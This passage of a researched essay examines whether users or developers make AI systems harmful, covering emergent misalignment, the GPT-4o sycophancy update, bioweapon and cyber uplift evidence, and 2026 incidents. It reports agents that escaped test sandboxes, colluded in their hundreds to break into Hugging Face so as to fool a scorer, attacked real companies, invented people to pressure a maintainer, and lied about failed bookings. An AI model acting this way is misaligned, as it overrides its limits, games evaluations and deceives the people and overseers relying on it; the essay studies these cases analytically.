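Such a customer could cause it by accident. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, while for code, three quarters of the examples had to be bad. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on thousands of unchecked answers from an old chatbot, a quarter of them might be wrong. The risk would probably be lower if the answers came from people. Wang and colleagues saw only slight misalignment after fine-tuning on ordinary human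 writing, and only in models that had become somewhat incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written text reliably produced the full effect.

A customer could also misalign a model deliberately. Wang and colleagues point out that subtly wrong advice might get past a developer's checks on training data, because each example looks harmless on its own. In their tests, the toxic persona component rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers. A developer that runs a fine-tuning service could check every customer's model for this rise, but nobody can require the same check of a person who trains a downloaded model at home.

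### Learning from users' approval

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is an early example of users corrupting a machine. Microsoft gave it the character of a good-natured young American woman. Within hours, it was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline, and the company's head of research apologized two days after the launch (Vanian 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

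Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a specific vulnerability in Tay, but The Next Web (2016) noted that the company did not explain what the vulnerability was. So it is unclear how much Tay learned from its users and how much it just repeated. Tay is also poor evidence about carelessness, since its attackers acted on purpose. If anyone was careless, it was Microsoft, which had tested Tay's filters on a small group before opening it to all of Twitter.

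Current chatbots normally learn from users only when the developer trains a new version on their conversations or ratings. Such training can go wrong even when nobody attacks the system, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025.

After fine-tuning a model on good answers, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them with a combination of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For an update that it finished releasing on 25 April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

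OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early explanation that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

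Before the release, expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it despite the testers' concern. It later called this "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and the withdrawal took about a day. The people who pressed thumbs-up had not been careless, since OpenAI had asked them only whether they liked a reply, and the company accepted that it was responsible for interpreting their answers.

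Training can produce more extreme behavior when user approval is the only thing it rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on the approval of users simulated by another language model. In each round, the model talked to these users, their reactions became positive or negative labels, and training made the approved replies more likely and the others less likely.

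Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence and approved when the model encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. In another setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a flight. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

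In a more realistic version of the drug conversations, only 2 per cent of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. It therefore harmed only the vulnerable users whose feedback had taught it to do so. This behaviour wins more approval than treating everyone alike. If 98 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 people, while a model that can tell the groups apart pleases all 100.

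The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training examples. The added data did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. They also had a second model discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the trained model stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of the trip.

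The study simulated its users because repeatedly releasing such a model to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies, which seems likely after the GPT-4o update. Some users might also deliberately give misleading ratings to train bad behaviour into a model. But ratings affect a model only if a developer trains on them, and the developer also decides how much weight to give them relative to other signals.

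These models learned to exploit users more than to be hostile. Their written reasoning almost always justified a harmful reply as good for the user. A model that says whatever people will approve of can do a lot of damage, but it has no general tendency to turn against humanity, because most people wouldn't approve of that.

### Stories about evil machines

The remaining possibility is that people make models malevolent by writing about malevolent machines. If most AIs described in a model's training text are treacherous, then when a developer tells the model to act as an AI assistant, it may predict that the assistant is treacherous too. This idea is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

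In the essay *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a version of this claim. He argues that developers left the assistant's character badly underspecified and that models fill it in partly from what people say about language models. If so, people who warn about AI would be partly responsible for what they fear. Hubinger, whose 2023 paper considered prompts that make a model imitate a hostile AI, replied that he agreed with almost all of the essay but doubted that discussing possible future misalignment has a substantial effect.

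In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most material about AI removed, including stories of evil machines. Two more learned from ordinary text plus machine-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems faced important choices. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

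The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model had to choose whether to design its successor to be faithful to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether the effect spread to other situations. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any training as an assistant.

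| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Good examples clearly helped, but the evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. When the model had two options, the documents about badly behaved AI took it from slightly better than chance to about chance. They had no effect in the other situations. The added text was about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly as much as 40,000 novels, so a single novelist or blogger is unlikely to have much effect. Removing text about AI made a bigger difference, but the filter also removed technical and neutral discussion, so we can't tell which part mattered.

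Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to act as assistants. When they also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had learned from ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the one with good examples 9 per cent. The model that had learned from bad examples did better than the one with ordinary text. This may be because a model is easier to train out of a kind of bad behaviour if it has seen that behaviour clearly portrayed. Bad examples did have a lasting effect when the researchers added them only near the end of the original training, so their effect depends on timing, which the developer controls. Choices in a two-option quiz are a limited guide to what a capable agent would do.

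Vetter and colleagues investigated the same question by searching a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the components behind emergent misalignment. Many were about fictional villains, domination or abuse, and others were sarcastic or mocking pieces on all kinds of subjects. This doesn't prove that the models learned the components from such text, especially since the models' training data is secret.

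They then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, lightly cleaned up and paired with suitable questions. At most 4.6 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and in that case a third were incoherent. When they instead used new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini had written with the same documents as inspiration, up to 11 per cent of answers were misaligned and far fewer were incoherent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that models learn about villains from stories, and that fine-tuning on an assistant's bad answers then makes the assistant act like one. If they are right, training a model on a novel about a murderous computer is much less dangerous than training it on a few thousand examples of an assistant giving bad advice.

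### Who has the power

People who only talk to a chatbot have almost no power over its weights. Their ratings and conversations affect the model only if the developer trains on them, and then only in combination with those of many others. Users can help to make a model worse, as they did with GPT-4o, but the developer chooses the training signal, tests the result and can bring back the old version.

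Customers who fine-tune a model can substantially change how it behaves, but only in their own copy. The developer can't prevent this by giving the model a better character beforehand. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not protect a model against emergent misalignment. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore has to check the customer's data and the finished model, or refuse to fine-tune its most capable models. Someone who downloads open weights avoids these checks and can also publish the altered copy.

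Developers have most of the control over a model's training. They choose the original text, the reward signals and the tests, and they decide whether anyone else may train the model. The strong claim is most plausible when a customer carelessly fine-tunes a model that is already extremely capable. This could make the model erratically hostile, but the customer could do it only if the developer had offered the model for fine-tuning or published its weights.

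## How much a model adds to a malicious user's power

Someone who wants to hurt a great many people can look for help from libraries, search engines and accomplices, all of which existed long before chatbots. The case for fearing that language models will spread rare and deadly skills therefore depends on how much more such a person can do with a model than without one.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used the term "marginal risk" for the danger that models with open weights add beyond that of older technology, such as web search, and of models whose weights companies keep to themselves. A model that only repeats Wikipedia's information on a disease adds nothing to the risk, however alarming its answer looks.

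Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who warns of a particular misuse to identify the attacker, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of what the model adds, consider how people could defend against the added risk, and state their own assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could still be right, but on their own they didn't show that open models had increased the risk.

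How much a model adds to a malicious user's power varies considerably with the misuse. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found little added risk from open models that search software for security flaws, because attackers had long used automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They found considerable added risk from faked sexual images of real people, which open image models had made easy for anyone to produce.

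### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula gives the marginal risk of mass harm:

extra expected successes per year = N × p × (q₁ − q₀)

N is the number of users, and p is the share of them who intend mass harm and make an attempt in a given year. Their chance of success is q₀ without the model and q₁ with it.

These invented numbers show how the formula works. Let N be 1 billion and p be 1 in 10 million, so that 100 users make an attempt each year. If each has a 0.01 per cent chance of success without the model and a 0.02 per cent chance with it, the model adds 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 successes a year, or about one a century. The model doubles each attacker's chance of success, but the increase is small because that chance was tiny without it. The increase may still be far too large. If each success killed a million people, the model would add an average of 10,000 deaths a year.

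Suppose the developer adds a safeguard that stops 90 of the 100 from getting the model's help, and half of those 90 turn to another model that is just as useful. The other 45 have only their original chance of success. Although the safeguard blocks 90% of the 100 from using the model, it prevents only 45 × 0.0001 = 0.0045 successes a year, or 45% of the added risk.

The table shows what happens to both results when one of the invented numbers changes.

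| Change | Successes the model adds per year | Successes the safeguard prevents per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.0045 |
| 1 user in 1 million makes an attempt | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| The model raises the chance of success to 1 per cent | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Everyone who is stopped switches to another model | 0.01 | 0 |
| No one who is stopped switches | 0.01 | 0.009 |

Developers know roughly how many accounts they have, but nobody knows the other inputs. No survey could detect a group as rare as one person in ten million. Too few people have tried to kill large numbers of people with disease for anyone to estimate q₀ from past attempts. A developer can count the requests its filters block, but it rarely learns whether the people who made them gave up or went elsewhere. Two careful people could therefore use this formula and get answers that differ by a factor of a hundred. Experiments can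 narrow the disagreement mainly by showing how q₁ compares with q₀.

The formula is also a simplification. A model might raise p by making an attack that once looked hopeless seem feasible. Users differ in skill, so a better calculation would treat novices and experts separately and add the results. The formula also counts only harm. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework, too, offers no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the added risk.

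### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen such questions.

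Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Chance easily explains the difference. The group with models did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent. It also had more people complete each of 21 steps, out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access may have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

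In the invented example, a ratio of 1.4 would add about 0.004 successes a year instead of 0.01. The ends of the interval would give a fall of about 0.003 and a rise of about 0.016. These are rough estimates, because a student's chance of growing cells is very different from a terrorist's chance of starting an epidemic.

The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures, but records of what participants did suggest that they helped so little because they often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and a novice may not recognise such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show the manual steps. Over the eight weeks, participants with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

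Written tests had suggested otherwise. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which published one trial author's reflections on the result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer, in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. A model's ability to answer questions about laboratory work evidently doesn't mean it can help a novice complete that work.

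Experts had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 people with strong records in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters predicted a completion rate for the core tasks of 12 per cent with the internet alone and 27 per cent with models. Both forecasts were higher than the trial's actual results.

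The trial is only weak evidence that models add nothing. So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of completing them. Participants had four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

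Other features of the trial made the tasks easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they let participants do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and make the whole sequence work. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

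As of late 2026, the trial's greatest limitation is that its participants used models from mid-2025. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

### Newer models and trained users

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* gives a reason to expect current systems to help users more. Participants in the trial mostly asked a chatbot for advice and then did the work themselves. An agent can now do some biological design work on a computer by itself, so a novice doesn't have to learn the software and an expert can test many more designs. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also finds that models do better than people with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems.

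These results come mostly from screens and written answers, which overstated how much models helped novices in the laboratory. They may be a better guide to how much a model helps a trained biologist, who can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. A forum post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that researchers should worry less about novices and more about experts, because models will make experts dangerous first. The formula supports this. With invented numbers again, one trained biologist whose chance of success rises from 5 to 10 per cent adds 0.05 expected successes, five times as much as the 100 novices in the earlier example. But trained biologists who want to cause an epidemic may be extremely rare, and no one has run a public laboratory trial of this size on experts.

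Developers' own assessments have become less reassuring. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, it writes that "the evidence is no longer certain". It does not report having measured a danger, and it describes the stronger safeguards on its newer models as a precaution.

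Anthropic is also more confident in its safeguards against known weapons than against new ones. It designed its biological filter to keep novices from getting information about known agents that could cause a catastrophe, and it reports that the filter does this well. But the filter let through most of the work in two projects on new or redesigned toxins, both with plausible medical purposes. Anthropic concludes that a filter alone can't block the harmful uses of such research while allowing the beneficial ones.

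### Attacks on computers

The evidence that models add to an attacker's power is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of a separate set of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

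The model failed on a second simulation, which included industrial control systems. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10, up from 3 of 10. Chance could account for the rise on the company network, given so few attempts, but no model had completed the second simulation before.

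AISI has struggled to keep its estimates of progress up to date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, but Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that rate. Two models are too few to tell whether the trend has changed or this was a single jump.

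AISI tested models by themselves and did not compare people with and without them, so its results give only a rough, indirect idea of marginal risk. A person with no training has almost no chance of taking over such a network alone, so a model that succeeds in three to six attempts out of ten would supply nearly all of the ability. An expert who could do the same job in 20 hours would mainly save time by using the model.

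Both conclusions apply only to weakly defended networks. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. Nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Most criminals also couldn't use the model, because Anthropic had limited access to it.

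### What attackers have done with Claude

Real attackers have nevertheless done a great deal with weaker models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the same largely automated approach.

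In one of its newer cases, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for theft and extortion, used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A French-speaking activist working alone took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform.

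People suffered actual losses in these cases, but it is hard to know how much smaller the losses would have been without Claude. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Anthropic's evidence links the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage operation. Such groups had a good chance of success without a model, and Claude probably added mainly speed and scale. The case of the lone activist is better evidence of a large gain in ability. Anthropic's investigators judged that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but they had no comparison group like the one in the laboratory trial.

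Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users no longer stood out for their technical skill, but for how well they organised the work of AI systems. The number of banned accounts can't provide a value for p in the formula, because it includes only the users Anthropic caught, one person may hold many accounts, and hardly any computer criminals are trying to cause mass death.

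The September report has fewer weapons cases, and they are less conclusive. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic notes that the people in its weapons development cases already had the hardware and relevant expertise, so the model replaced software engineers more than weapons specialists.

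The five biological cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. It regards the cases as evidence that researchers connected with hostile states evade its controls to do work that could have military uses, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat. In the case most relevant to pandemics, which involved bird flu research, Anthropic's filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models, and the company estimates that the models' help was mainly clerical.

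### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm some of the account of cyber misuse. AISI's independent tests show that models can carry out long attacks, and Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on one of the Russian group's methods. But nobody outside can reproduce the judgement of how much each attacker would have achieved without Claude, which matters most for marginal risk.

Anthropic's biological cases are harder to check. The company withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and many of the scientific details. This was sensible, because the details could help an attacker and the scientists may be innocent, but it means other experts can't judge whether the work was dangerous or whether Claude contributed much to it. Nor can they check the company's statement that it can no longer rule out serious help from current models. The laboratory trial doesn't show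 whether current models can give such help, because it tested novices using older ones.

Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, and it says they are not typical misuse. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company uses its cases to argue for vetting users and keeping their data. Critics already suspect it of wanting to do both for other reasons. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who is uneasy that companies must make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight, an objection that would apply even if every judgement were correct.

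### How long a restriction can matter

In the invented example, half of the people whom the safeguard stopped turned to another model. Anthropic's cases show that some users do this. One service for life scientists automatically used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

A restriction can still help if the substitute is worse. If the 45 people who switch find a model that gives them only half as much extra help, the safeguard prevents 0.00675 successes a year instead of 0.0045. How much a restriction achieves therefore depends partly on how far the best unrestricted model is behind the restricted one.

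A determined person can get at least as much help as open-weight models provide, because no developer can restrict their use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run, and that AISI expects defenders to have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

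If this gap persists, restricting a given level of cyber capability will matter for about half a year. A safeguard that prevented 0.0045 successes a year and became useless after six months would prevent 0.00225 in total. But developers can restrict each new model in turn, which would keep most malicious users about half a year behind the best systems. That delay is valuable if software companies use it to repair flaws, but it would do much less against a new pathogen unless governments used it to prepare.

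Open models may lag further behind closed ones in the most dangerous abilities than in average performance. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 outperformed the other leading open model but was far behind the best American ones at offensive cyber tasks, and failed at the hardest levels. Its safeguards did not block these tasks. A criminal could therefore easily get help from Kimi K3, but less capable help than the best closed models could give.

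Developers may also have influence over the lag. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of using fake accounts and resellers to collect Claude's answers in bulk and train their own models on them, a practice it calls illicit distillation. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous capabilities even when the copied answers contained little about biology or hacking, and it did not acquire Claude's safeguards. If so, stopping bulk copying would delay dangerous open models. It would also protect Anthropic's business, which gives the company a commercial reason to make this argument. Anthropic has not published enough about the copying for outsiders to calculate how many months it takes off the lag.

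## Whether users or developers caused the worst failures so far

The strong claim is about people who intend no harm, unlike the spies and thieves who used Claude. It can be tested against the events of 2026, when agents several times broke into outside computers that nobody had asked them to attack. The table shows who set the goal and who granted access in the best-documented cases.

| Incident | Who set the goal | Who granted the access | What the model did | Harm |
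|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, in a research task | OpenAI, with reduced safeguards | Broke into a government website | Access to non-public files, apparently no patient records |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, in a hacking test | OpenAI, which meant to keep the agents off the internet | Escaped the test and attacked a company | Intrusion on 41 servers, theft of private code and data |
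| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, in a hacking test | Anthropic and a partner, by mistake | Kept attacking a company it knew was real | Theft of credentials and access to several hundred rows of data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | The same | Published malicious software | Infection of 15 systems, theft of one company's credentials |
| Internal Claude model | The same | The same | Broke into a company, then stopped | Intrusion into one application |
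| UK test runs, July | AISI | AISI, on purpose | Tried to plant malicious code | None found |

No customer set the goal or granted the access in any of these cases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, published the results of six days' work at the company that same day, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had discovered one another through a shared store of software packages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,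 and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, out of the test's 898, that no model has ever solved. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be very persistent, and agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they had to work.

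The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained them. In this account, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never set up such a check, and the agents could have just handed in the flags.

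Wijk and colleagues give much more evidence about motive, because they analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But they had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. In both accounts, the agents being studied were trying to pass OpenAI's exam.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined it because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This was serious misalignment but not malevolence, since the agents did not aim to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying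 to break things".

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. On 8 May an agent in training, stuck on a spreadsheet task that needed files it couldn't access, tried to reach the internet through the package store. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. Staff traced a security alarm on 27 June to the hacking test, but those on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents overloaded the package store on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these warnings.

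Some users were careless too, but they were users of Hugging Face who had left their login credentials where anyone on the internet could find them. The agents used those credentials to get in.

### Models that took real companies for part of a test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

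The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The third, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was not part of the exercise.

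Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This is reasonable for the research model, which acted on false information and stopped when it learned the truth, but much less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after learning it. Anthropic suggests newer models may behave better but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems it could attack.

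Other developers have had similar failures. Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during tests in May, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. The report also lists Meta among the developers that admitted in 2026 that one of their models had got into real systems.

### A harmless question about medical spending

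The break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, is a better test of the claim about users, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, a task any student or journalist might give it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what happened from documents the Australian government released in November. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal, where it retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

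OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the portal held only aggregate figures, according to The Insider. The harm therefore seems to have been small, but the agent had treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

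OpenAI's security team found the breach by reviewing billions of training and test runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. The company did not notify the Australian agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September. It emailed a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI's delay, but he also wanted to know why the government's own systems hadn't detected the intrusion.

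If a member of the public had set this task, it would be hard to call them careless, because someone who asks for spending figures can reasonably expect the agent to report that some aren't available.

### What a test without safeguards shows

AISI's July tests show most clearly how safeguards affect the interpretation of such incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

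In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which normally block dangerous requests and actions. In some runs it had also misconfigured the task, which made it wrongly appear impossible to complete within the limits of the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

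Switching off a filter doesn't give a model a new inclination to attack people. It shows what the model will do when nothing stops it. A simplified formula separates the two parts of the risk:

chance of a harmful action = a × b

Here a is the chance that the model attempts the action, and b is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. With no safeguards, b is 1, so the test measures only a, and only for hard hacking tasks. To use invented numbers, if a model attempted something harmful in one run out of five, and safeguards stopped 999 attempts out of 1,000, the harmful action would succeed in one run out of 5,000.

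AISI's results give only a rough estimate of *a*. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

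OpenAI tested its safeguards in a version of ExploitGym designed after the attack. The instructions and software from its public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure. This mainly lowers a, since the model makes fewer attempts. OpenAI also has a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, which lowers b. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face transcripts that OpenAI checked. These findings are preliminary and come from the company that sells the products, but they are a good reason not to apply the test results directly to ordinary customers.

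They are weaker evidence about cases like Medicare. A filter can block the ExploitGym request at the start because it is openly about hacking, but a question about medical spending contains nothing for it to flag. Protection then depends on the model avoiding harmful actions and on software that checks each action.

### Cheating that training rewards

A developer can also make a model worse without any user involvement. If a model in reinforcement learning finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, training strengthens the cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking.

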